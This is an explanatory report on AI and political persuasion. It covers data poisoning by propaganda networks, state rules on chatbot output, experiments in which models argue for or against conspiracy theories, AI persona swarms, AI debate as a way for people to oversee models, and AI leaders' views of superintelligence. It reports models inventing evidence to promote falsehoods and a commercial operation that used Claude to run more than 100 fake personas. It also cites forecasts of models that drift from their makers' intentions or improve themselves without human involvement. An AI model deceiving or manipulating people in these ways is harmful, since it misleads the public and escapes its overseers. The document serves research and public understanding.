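The best-known suspected attempt to influence language models is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The network published millions of articles in 2024, but hardly anyone visits the sites. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, suggested in early 2025 that the articles might be intended for language models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". It inferred this from the network's behaviour, but payment per article would also explain that behaviour.

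NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, then tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. It prompted each chatbot about each claim in three ways: with a neutral question, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and with a request to write something promoting it. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their 450 replies, and seven of the ten cited Pravda sites directly.

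Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. Only 5% of the replies they collected from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claims were disputed. Most of these references came in replies to questions about obscure claims that reputable outlets had barely covered. They conclude that the chatbots referred to Pravda sites because little other information was available, and that there was little sign of successful grooming.

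The two results are compatible. NewsGuard tested what happens when someone asks about a falsehood that the network is already pushing, and two-thirds of its questions used loaded terms. Its figure is a poor guide to the share of ordinary conversations affected, which must be far smaller. Neither audit can establish with much confidence whether chatbots picked up the claims in training or through search, though a chatbot that cites a recent article has presumably just found it. If the problem is a lack of reliable coverage, an assistant could say that it has found no reliable source, and a few good articles on the subject would also help.

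A government that controls its press may be able to influence AI models simply because its media end up in their training data. *Propaganda is already influencing large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found large amounts of text from China's state-coordinated media in openly available Chinese training data, and found that commercial models had memorised distinctive phrases from it. Further training on such text made an open model's answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable, which shows that the material can cause a slant. Commercial models also answered more favourably in Chinese than in English, but this is weaker evidence because text in the two languages differs in many ways besides propaganda.

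Beijing presumably produced most of those articles for Chinese readers, and their effect on foreign companies' models may be a by-product. That effect is probably also harder to remove than the Pravda network's. A developer can block 150 websites, but dropping everything that echoes the Chinese state press would also remove a lot of ordinary Chinese-language news.

### What governments require of models at home

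China regulates the output of chatbots offered to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

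A 2024 technical standard turns this into a test. The company draws up at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company also draws up at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. To comply, the model therefore has to give acceptable answers about politics rather than avoid the subject altogether.

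Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also refused more often when the questions were in English, which suggests that their developers trained in some of the refusals, and that learning from a censored internet doesn't explain them all. Users have more trouble noticing an answer that omits sensitive information than a refusal.

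The US government has tried to influence AI models through its purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking". Truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to be kept out of models.

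In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget explained how agencies should apply it. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and new contracts must make compliance a condition of payment. Much of the burden is paperwork. Vendors supply their usage policies, documents describing the model, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. The guidance does not list forbidden answers.

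| | China's measures | The US order |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Federal agencies and, through contracts, the companies that sell them language models |
| What the rule covers | What the public can read | What government employees use |
| What happens to a company that refuses | It cannot lawfully offer the service | It loses federal business and may have to pay the cost of removing its model |

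The American order has far less force than China's rules. An American company can sell the public a chatbot with any politics it likes, and the order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But the order may still affect ordinary users. Keeping a separate model for the government costs money, so a company that wants federal contracts might adjust the one everybody uses. An administration that decides which ideas count as dogma also has some influence over what a cautious vendor considers neutral. These concerns are plausible, but there is little evidence for them so far, and they are not comparable to China's refusal test.

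Chinese rules can also affect users abroad, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, which retain whatever the developers trained into them. In September 2025 a US government testing centre ran DeepSeek models on its own servers and found that they repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The centre belongs to a rival government, but its finding is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

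### Would people trust a rival country's AI?

A Chinese chatbot's slant matters less if people discount what it tells them about politics. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested whether they do on 403 American adults. Each participant read about a new model, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one, and then debated it for three rounds. They debated either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid. Both models were in fact OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's starting position.

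The researchers had predicted that labeling the model as Chinese would make it less persuasive. Before the conversation, participants did have less trust in the Chinese-labeled model's character and intentions, though not in its competence, but the label made no detectable difference to how much the model persuaded them. People in every group changed their answers substantially, and those who thought they were talking to a Chinese model did not argue back more or concede less. Further statistical tests largely indicated that any real difference in persuasion was small.

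Liu and colleagues conclude that labels showing where a model comes from may offer weak protection against foreign influence. That seems right for the two topics they tested, but neither topic set China against the United States. The introduction also flattered both models and described a company, with no hint of government involvement. Someone who is unconcerned by ZhengheAI's views about social media might react differently if it argued that Taiwan belongs to China.

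### Swarms

Jonas Kunst, one of the researchers behind that experiment, is also a senior author of a paper that forecasts that effective fake accounts will not stay rare. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes groups of AI personas that each keep a stable identity and memory. The personas would coordinate towards a shared goal while each writing in its own way, adjust to how people respond, and need little human supervision.

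Such a swarm could shift opinion by making a view look popular, without having to win arguments. Suppose 12 of the 30 regulars in a town's online forum are personas run by one program. They chat about parking and football for a year, and then several of them mention, in different words and on different days, that they no longer support the mayor. A real regular sees what looks like a shift in local opinion and may go along with it. Schroeder and colleagues call this a false consensus, and think it could be more damaging than any single false story. The same personas could also test many versions of a message and keep whichever worked, or fill the web with text for future models to learn from.

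In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas for several clients. The operation used Claude to write comments and to decide when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, although none of their content went viral. Anthropic expects this kind of operation to become more common.

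These operations are still some way from the forecast by Schroeder and colleagues, and none had all the features it describes. People set the goals for those accounts, the Chinese programme reportedly employs hundreds of operators, and the Russians in Latin America relied on unwitting human staff. The lack of a confirmed example is weaker evidence that such swarms don't exist than it would be for older bot networks, which investigators often found because many accounts posted the same words. A competent swarm would vary its wording, and one designed to work slowly might never rise above Category 1 on the Breakout Scale.

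## Does AI persuasion favour truth or power?

Fake accounts and slanted assistants would matter less if sound arguments usually beat unsound ones, and there is a hopeful case that they do. People are not especially gullible, and strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones. A true claim usually has more and better evidence behind it than a false one. Once AI lets every side produce as many arguments as it likes with almost no effort, the quality of those arguments should decide the outcome, and the side with the truth should win more often than it does now.

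But in the contest with expert persuaders, false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones, and a persuader willing to make things up has more arguments to choose from.

### The conspiracy experiments

The best support for the hope that AI persuasion favours truth came in 2024, when Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* in *Science*. They asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why, then had a version of GPT-4 answer those reasons with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. However, the model only argued against the theories, so the experiment could not show whether it would have been as persuasive arguing for them.

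Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, using four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part, so that their belief had room to rise or fall. They then talked to a model instructed either to debunk the theory or to promote it. In every experiment except the one on accuracy, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

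| Model | Change in belief when told to debunk (points) | Change in belief when told to promote (points) | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | −11.0 | +4.6 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 89% |

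Truth had no consistent advantage on average unless the researchers asked for accuracy. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, since standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. But debunking produced more very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion. Promotion mostly convinced people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking got a smaller number to largely abandon it.

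Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promotion by about two-thirds and left debunking roughly as effective as before. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model did not do so, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did promote the theory, the effect was only 64% of its usual size. The remaining effect is harder to prevent, because a model can arrange true statements to suggest a false conclusion, which researchers call paltering, and a fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would find little to object to.

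When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 tried to in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 63% and refused outright in 16%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among people who were supposed to hear the case for it. A developer can therefore build a capable model that favours the truth on such questions, but Anthropic, Google and xAI had not done so with the models in this experiment.

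Corrections also worked. Straight after hearing the case for a theory, participants learned that the AI might have deceived them, and an AI rebutted the false claims one by one in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19 points and ended about 6 points below where it had started. But these were ideal conditions. The correction came within minutes, addressed the exact claims the person had heard, and included an admission of possible deceit. Someone misled by a chatbot in private is unlikely to get any of that.

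Truth had its clearest advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would publish a supporting post by 24 percentage points and raised the proportion who would publish an opposing one by 22. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised the proportion who would publish a supporting post by about 9 points, a borderline result that could be due to chance. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promotion did.

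Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, a debunking chatbot could influence many people who never talk to it, while one that promotes falsehoods would have less of this indirect influence. But nobody in the experiment posted anything, and a person who fears looking foolish in front of colleagues may not fear this in a forum of fellow believers.

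### Questions with right answers

Conspiracy theories are an odd test because people can rarely find out for certain that they were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with definite answers, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Participants answered 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for either the right answer or the wrong one.

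In one of the experiments, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. On the last question, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. GPT-5 persuaded people 78% and 63% of the time, and the difference between those two rates could be due to chance. Human advisers did worst, at 26%, when they had to defend a wrong answer they had not chosen themselves. Some of truth's advantage in ordinary arguments may therefore come from people being bad at arguing for things they don't believe. AI may weaken that advantage, although the experiment was too small to show that it was smaller for GPT-5 than for humans.

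Feedback made a much larger difference. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% for the reliable model and 48% for the unreliable one. People get feedback soon after trying an assistant's bread recipe, but they may never find out whether its account of a tax reform was fair.

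### Competing persuaders in theory

So far, each listener has heard from only one persuader. In an election or a policy debate, both sides could use AI, and each might then expose the other's lies and omissions.

Economists have studied when this should happen. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) models several interested parties who choose what evidence to gather and then report it to a decision-maker, who updates their beliefs according to the rules of probability (hence "Bayesian").

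Suppose a city is voting on a tram line. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that it would pay for itself, and voters will approve it if they come to think the chance is at least 50%. The builder commissions a study and chooses its design, which voters can see. A study that always got the right answer would win approval 30% of the time. The builder can do better with a study that passes every good tram line and also three in seven of the bad ones. After a pass, the chance that the line pays for itself is

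0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

That is just enough, so the builder now wins 60% of the time without telling a single lie.

An opponent can also commission a study, which can add to what voters learned from the builder's study but cannot erase it. For example, the opponent could run a test that proves that a few of the lines that passed the builder's study are good. That would lower the odds that the rest are good to just under 50%, so voters would reject them. But the builder would then gain by adding another test. Whenever voters are left uncertain, one side can do better by revealing more, so the only stable outcome is that voters learn whether the line would pay for itself.

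In this model, adding persuaders or making their interests diverge more never makes the result less informative. The model assumes that evidence costs nothing, that each side can gather any evidence it likes, and that voters see which studies each side ran and can verify the results. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that competition can help or hurt when what each side can reveal is limited. In a laboratory game built on similar rules, Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that two competing senders revealed more than one did, but less than the theory predicts and far less than the whole truth.

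The assumption that people can verify claims fits AI conversations worst. If a chatbot tells a voter that trams in Lyon cut traffic by 40%, the voter usually doesn't know whether that is true, and a rival chatbot can offer a different number. Voters are also assumed to hear both sides, but someone who discusses the tram with one campaign's chatbot may never talk to the other's.

### Competing arguments in experiments

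Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how real people respond to opposing messages in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They studied framing, the choice of which aspect of an issue to emphasise. Earlier experiments had mostly shown people one side's frame or nothing at all, and Chong and Druckman argued that this exaggerated how much framing matters in politics. They wrote a strong frame and a weak one for each side of two disputes, over limits on urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of the frames mattered most, so a weak argument may not cancel a strong one just because people hear both.

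Most research on AI persuasion compares an AI's argument with a chat about something neutral, so the criticism of one-sided experiments applies to it too. The effects are real, but they are likely to be smaller in a contested campaign.

Timing also affects whether opposing messages cancel each other out. They can do so when they arrive together, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Dynamic public opinion*. When they arrive at different times, people tend to forget the earlier argument and give more weight to the later one, as Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) explain in discussing Chong and Druckman's later work. But people who form a firm opinion at the start tend to defend it while it is fresh in their minds. Two campaigns with identical chatbots might therefore not cancel each other out if one reached most voters last.

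The most direct tests of opposing AI persuaders come from AI safety research, where researchers hope people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do by judging debates between two of them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptics, who judged factual claims about the disease. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (61% before, 60% after).

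When the single adviser was right and the judge wrong, 75% of judges switched to the right answer, compared with 51% who switched to the wrong answer when the adviser was wrong and the judge right. But more judges had started out right than wrong, so of the 223 sessions in which the adviser disagreed with the judge, about 62 ended with the judge corrected and 71 with the judge misled. A persuader who argues for truth and falsehood equally often can therefore make a fairly well-informed public less accurate, even though truth is more persuasive.

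In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser again made no reliable difference. Since there were only two possible answers, 58% is not much better than guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighting some more than others, raised accuracy to 65%.

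Both experiments gave the two sides equal space and made sure that people heard both. That is more like a strictly moderated television debate than like two people each using a chatbot on their own phone. An apparent debate can also be rigged. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment with 480 people in Japan in which a second chatbot responded to the persuading chatbot's points. People tended to agree with the persuader when the second chatbot did. A company or campaign that controlled both chatbots could make the second one give in.

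### Who would gain power?

If AI argues about as persuasively for falsehood as for truth, the outcome depends more on who uses and supplies it. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways it could concentrate power.

Unequal access to AI could favour the powerful, because large companies, governments and rich campaigns could afford the most capable systems and use them to replace the professional persuaders they now employ. But differences in reach may matter more than differences between models. Suppose a small campaign has a model that moves people by 13 points and reaches 1% of voters, while a rich one has a model that moves people by 10 points and reaches 10%. The small campaign shifts average opinion by 0.13 points and the rich one by 1 point. A rival may not need a chatbot at all. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot running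 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, was no more persuasive than campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds.

The other way works even if everyone has equal access, because AI companies decide what their models will argue for. That control can be strong. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it mostly argued against them. Few people would object to that when the subject is chemtrails, but a company could use similar training to make its models argue for its own views on nuclear power, immigration or its own regulation, where it is no more likely to be right than its customers are.

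A supplier could also favour one side less visibly. A campaign can switch suppliers if its chatbot refuses to help, but it might not notice a chatbot that argues its case less persuasively than it could. In the conspiracy experiments, the accuracy instruction cut GPT-4o's effect from 11.9 points to 4.6 when it was promoting a theory. If a supplier held one side of a referendum to a strict standard of accuracy and let the other side's chatbot invent evidence, the two campaigns could pay the same price for very different amounts of persuasion.

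A company that can stop its model from promoting falsehoods can also make it favour a side. This power would be considerable if one or two companies supplied every capable model, and much weaker if campaigns could easily switch to a competitor or run a downloadable model themselves. But downloadable models would also free campaigns from the rules that stop GPT-5.2 from promoting falsehoods.

Cheap AI could also spread power more widely. A tenants' association that can't afford canvassers at £140 an hour could have a chatbot explain its case to every resident who visits its website. Hackenburg and colleagues think that small charities and grassroots campaigns might compete better with richer rivals, and that citizens might be better informed. They add that this depends on what the AI replaces. An 80% accurate chatbot would improve on a misleading leaflet but not on a careful newspaper article.

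The association would still have to get people to its website. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that traditional methods of persuasion currently scale better than chatbots, even though chatbots cost less per voter persuaded. Cheap advocacy should therefore help small groups most when people are already looking for them, as residents might be after getting a letter about their rent. It helps much less when a group has to buy strangers' attention, because its rivals can buy more.

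### Could AI entrench an ideology?

The most far-reaching fear is that whoever is in power when AI becomes people's main source of answers could keep a society's beliefs from changing. Rulers have long tried to do this with teachers, priests and censors, but those people can have doubts, and there are never enough of them to talk to every wavering citizen. An AI could respond to each doubt as it came up and keep doing so for generations.

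This would work only if people kept trusting the AI on matters they cannot check, which seems quite plausible. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues that compared GPT-5 with human advisers, people learned after each conversation whether the AI had been right. If it had been right on all four earlier questions, it persuaded them on the last one 90% of the time, compared with 55% if it had been right on only two. Its final answer was false about half the time in both cases. This resembles the assistant that Barnes imagined in 2021, which gains people's trust on everyday matters and then uses it elsewhere. A regime could likewise keep its assistant accurate on all other subjects so that people would believe its false claims about the regime.

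The persuasion would also have to last or be repeated indefinitely. Suppose a monthly conversation moves someone by 10 points, 40% of the effect survives each month, and the effects add up, which nobody has shown. The total would then level off at

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points.

If the conversations stopped, the effect would fall below 3 points within two months of that peak. Real effects may fade more slowly after the first month, but on these figures the beliefs would last only as long as someone kept control of the AI, so entrenching them would depend on rulers staying in power.

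It is less clear whether AI can keep people from changing their minds, because most experiments try to change them. In the US election experiment, talking to a chatbot that supported a person's own candidate had little effect, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. But those people had little room to become more favourable, and nobody tested whether the conversation made them harder to win over later. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), an exploratory study of 336 people, suggests that people with extreme views may hold them more firmly when a chatbot disagrees. If that finding holds up, rival chatbots might do little to change the minds of committed believers.

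Finally, the rulers would have to keep other persuasive AI away from the public. Otherwise AI could weaken beliefs as easily as strengthen them. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found in an experiment with a representative US sample that AI reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, and the effects lasted a month. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, so a population that trusts AI is also open to persuasion by a dissident's chatbot.

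The exclusion of rivals looks like the most important of these assumptions, and persuasive skill alone cannot achieve it. A government could try to exclude them by law, as China already does in part by regulating what chatbots may tell the public. A sect could tell its members to consult only an approved assistant. Entrenchment would be much harder in a country where people can freely switch between assistants with different owners, unless the owners all wanted people to believe the same thing.

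## What futures do AI developers promote?

Rival AI companies might all want people to believe the same thing about AI. Most of their leaders have said publicly that superintelligence is close and could make nearly everyone better off. The leaders disagree about who should control it, and by the end of 2026 two were also asking for limits on it.

### Altman: from abundance to limits

Sam Altman's view of superintelligence has moved from alarm to optimism and part of the way back. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he called it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* recalls. In *The Intelligence Age*, a September 2024 essay, he expected people to fix the climate and establish a space colony, and thought superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then would end in March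 2030, and three thousand in December 2032. Axios' *Shield your eyes*, a guide to the industry's manifestos, reprints the essay's main passages. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that the takeoff had already started, but that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

In 2026 Sam Altman talked more about control. In February he told a summit in India that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them (Sharma 2026, *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres*). In the same speech he said that concentrating AI in one company or country would be ruinous, and he warned against accepting totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer (Digital Watch, *Keynote-Sam Altman*).

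In October Altman applied the same worry to the AI itself, saying on a podcast that he would rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion. Parekh (2026), in *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future*, summarises his reasoning that society is robust because many people keep one another in check, and that many AIs could do the same. But that requires the AIs to differ. A trillion copies of one company's model would have the same training, and so probably many of the same errors and default answers. Altman's 2025 fear that one model could subtly persuade the whole world would apply to those copies too.

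That month Altman also told OpenAI's staff about three ways the race could end, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported. The Chinese news site Huxiu summarises them as an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a merger of the leading labs, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. He preferred the first and rejected the third. He added that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while waiting for the others to agree.

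On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

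OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard for the model as choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Language models have been better than people at this task for years. Perplexity can rank models against each other, but someone would still have to work out which score means a model is too far ahead of people. OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which is closer to what matters but harder to express as a number.

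Altman was still optimistic on a podcast released on 6 December, where he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" and predicted nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. He also said governments would need to limit how intelligent AI gets relative to people, a conclusion he found hard to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist" (Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

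### Amodei: a great future behind a great danger

Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which he runs. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is about thirteen times as long as *The Intelligence Age* and more specific. He predicted that AI would bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, defeating most diseases and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. He thought that AI powerful enough to do this could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

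Amodei proposed five limits on what such an AI could do. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), a study of the two 2024 essays, lists them as the speed of the physical world, missing data, problems too complex to predict, constraints that come from people, and the laws of physics. As an example of the first, a cell culture takes days to grow, however clever the scientist is. Amodei also hoped that a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain a lasting lead over authoritarian states. He called the result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union fell.

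Amodei's 2026 essays are mostly about danger. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, describes how people might lose control of AI or an autocrat might seize power with it. "Humanity needs to wake up," he wrote, as quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. On 30 November, hours before Altman's post, the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Amodei feared that models might soon build better versions of themselves without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He announced that Anthropic would start training its next model at least six weeks late and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

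Amodei's view has changed less than Altman's. In 2024 he already thought most people were underestimating both the benefits and the risks. Since then he has gone from describing the risks to asking for the whole industry to slow down.

### Zuckerberg: a superintelligence for everyone

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks other AI developers have misidentified the danger. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which he published in August 2026, describes a world where everyone has a personal agent that works around the clock on their health, finances and hobbies. Zuckerberg's own agent plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter and orders the ingredients.

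He argues that nobody can build one superintelligence that is good for everybody, because people want different things, and that safety therefore has to come from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He thinks the worst outcome would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

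The lawyer example works because each side's lawyer can answer the other's, but some harms have no such symmetry. A person who released an engineered virus could infect millions of people before anyone else's superintelligent biologist had a vaccine ready. Platformer, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle a harm that people can't learn from and then fix. Zuckerberg does propose controlling dangerous materials and speeding up approval of new cures. He also says malicious people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so.

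Zuckerberg wants companies to reserve the great majority of computing power for people's own goals, but that would not preserve the balance if a self-improving AI became far more efficient and its methods did not spread quickly to all the other systems. He concedes that such an AI might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same power supply. If it did so while running on 5% of the world's computing power, it would have the equivalent of 5 × 100 = 500 units against 95 for everyone else. He thinks competitors copy most innovations within months, which may or may not be fast enough.

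Zuckerberg has moved back and forth on open source models, which anyone can download and modify. In 2024 he wrote that open source was necessary for a positive AI future. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he warned that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", and Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might release less. The 2026 essay calls it a mistake to restrict open source and says that Meta will soon resume releasing "some" open models.

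| | Altman | Amodei | Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast | Already "on the eve of the singularity" | Powerful AI possibly from 2026, then a century of biology in a decade | Superintelligence in public use within a few years |
| Who controls the systems | People, helped by many AIs that check one another | Careful developers and a coalition of democracies | Each user, through a personal agent |
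| Who benefits | Everyone, through science and cheaper goods | The sick, poor countries and democracies | Individuals and small businesses above all |
| Main danger | People lose control, or one company or country gains it | People lose control, or an autocrat seizes it | A few labs keep the best models for themselves |
| Role of government | Agree limits on capability and shared standards | Slow development and restrict chip exports | Speed up building, get early access to models, avoid delaying releases |

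### Musk, Hassabis, Suleyman and Alibaba

Elon Musk said in 2014 that by developing AI "we are summoning the demon", though he later founded a company to develop it. He has described superintelligence as "basically a digital god", according to Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*. In September 2025 he predicted that AI might be smarter than any single human at anything as soon as 2026, and probably smarter than all humans together in the 2030s. By late 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for 167 years, but it still could not do everything that a capable person can. Musk envisions both extreme danger and extreme plenty, with machines doing the work so that people don't have to.

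Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, wanted to develop AI more slowly. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), which condenses a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, reports that Hassabis expected scientists and world leaders to govern a lab that would develop AI and show it to the public only after solving the big problems. The merger of labs that Altman described to his staff is called the "Demis plan". Hassabis still promises an age of abundance, but he is now in a commercial race that Roose thinks he never wanted.

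In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that works within set limits and mostly tackles particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. His main fear is an autonomous system that nobody can contain, so he would give up some generality to keep AI under control.

In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a similar future at the company's cloud conference in September 2025. He outlined three stages in which AI learns from people, then acts for them, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. Wu was more open about the business side than most of his American counterparts. He expected the world to have only five or six giant cloud platforms eventually, and Alibaba intends to own one of them.

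### Visions from outside the companies

The best-known alarming forecast is *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and four co-authors. In the scenario, AI models supervise the development of newer models, which drift away from their makers' intentions. In one ending, the US and China keep racing to develop AI until humanity is extinct. In the other, people slow development in time and reach a future about as abundant as the one Altman describes.

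In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the models and so will set the pace of change. If they are right, a hospital with a superhuman AI diagnostician still has to retrain its staff, change its insurance and win over its patients. They would therefore put more effort into reforming institutions and making society resilient, rather than choose between preparing for superintelligence to remake society and defending things as they are.

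Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October, he told AI scientists that giving AI systems legal rights could obscure human responsibility, and that people must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. He thinks the ethical principles are mostly known already, but the world lacks institutions, especially international ones, to apply them.

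Donald Trump wants no such institutions. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that the US rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, and that his government would now call AI "Super Intelligence". Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, points out that Trump uses the word differently from the companies. They mean a machine that outthinks people, while Trump seems to be using it as a grander name for an American asset. Altman sometimes comes close to describing AI in Trump's way. He has long said that either the US and its allies build AI and spread the benefits, or authoritarian governments will use it to entrench their power (Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*).

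Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, responded to Zuckerberg's essay by proposing a "pro-human path". He wants governments to help pause advanced AI development, and companies to build AI as a controllable tool instead of a replacement for people (Fortune (2026)).

### How a vision attracts money and talent

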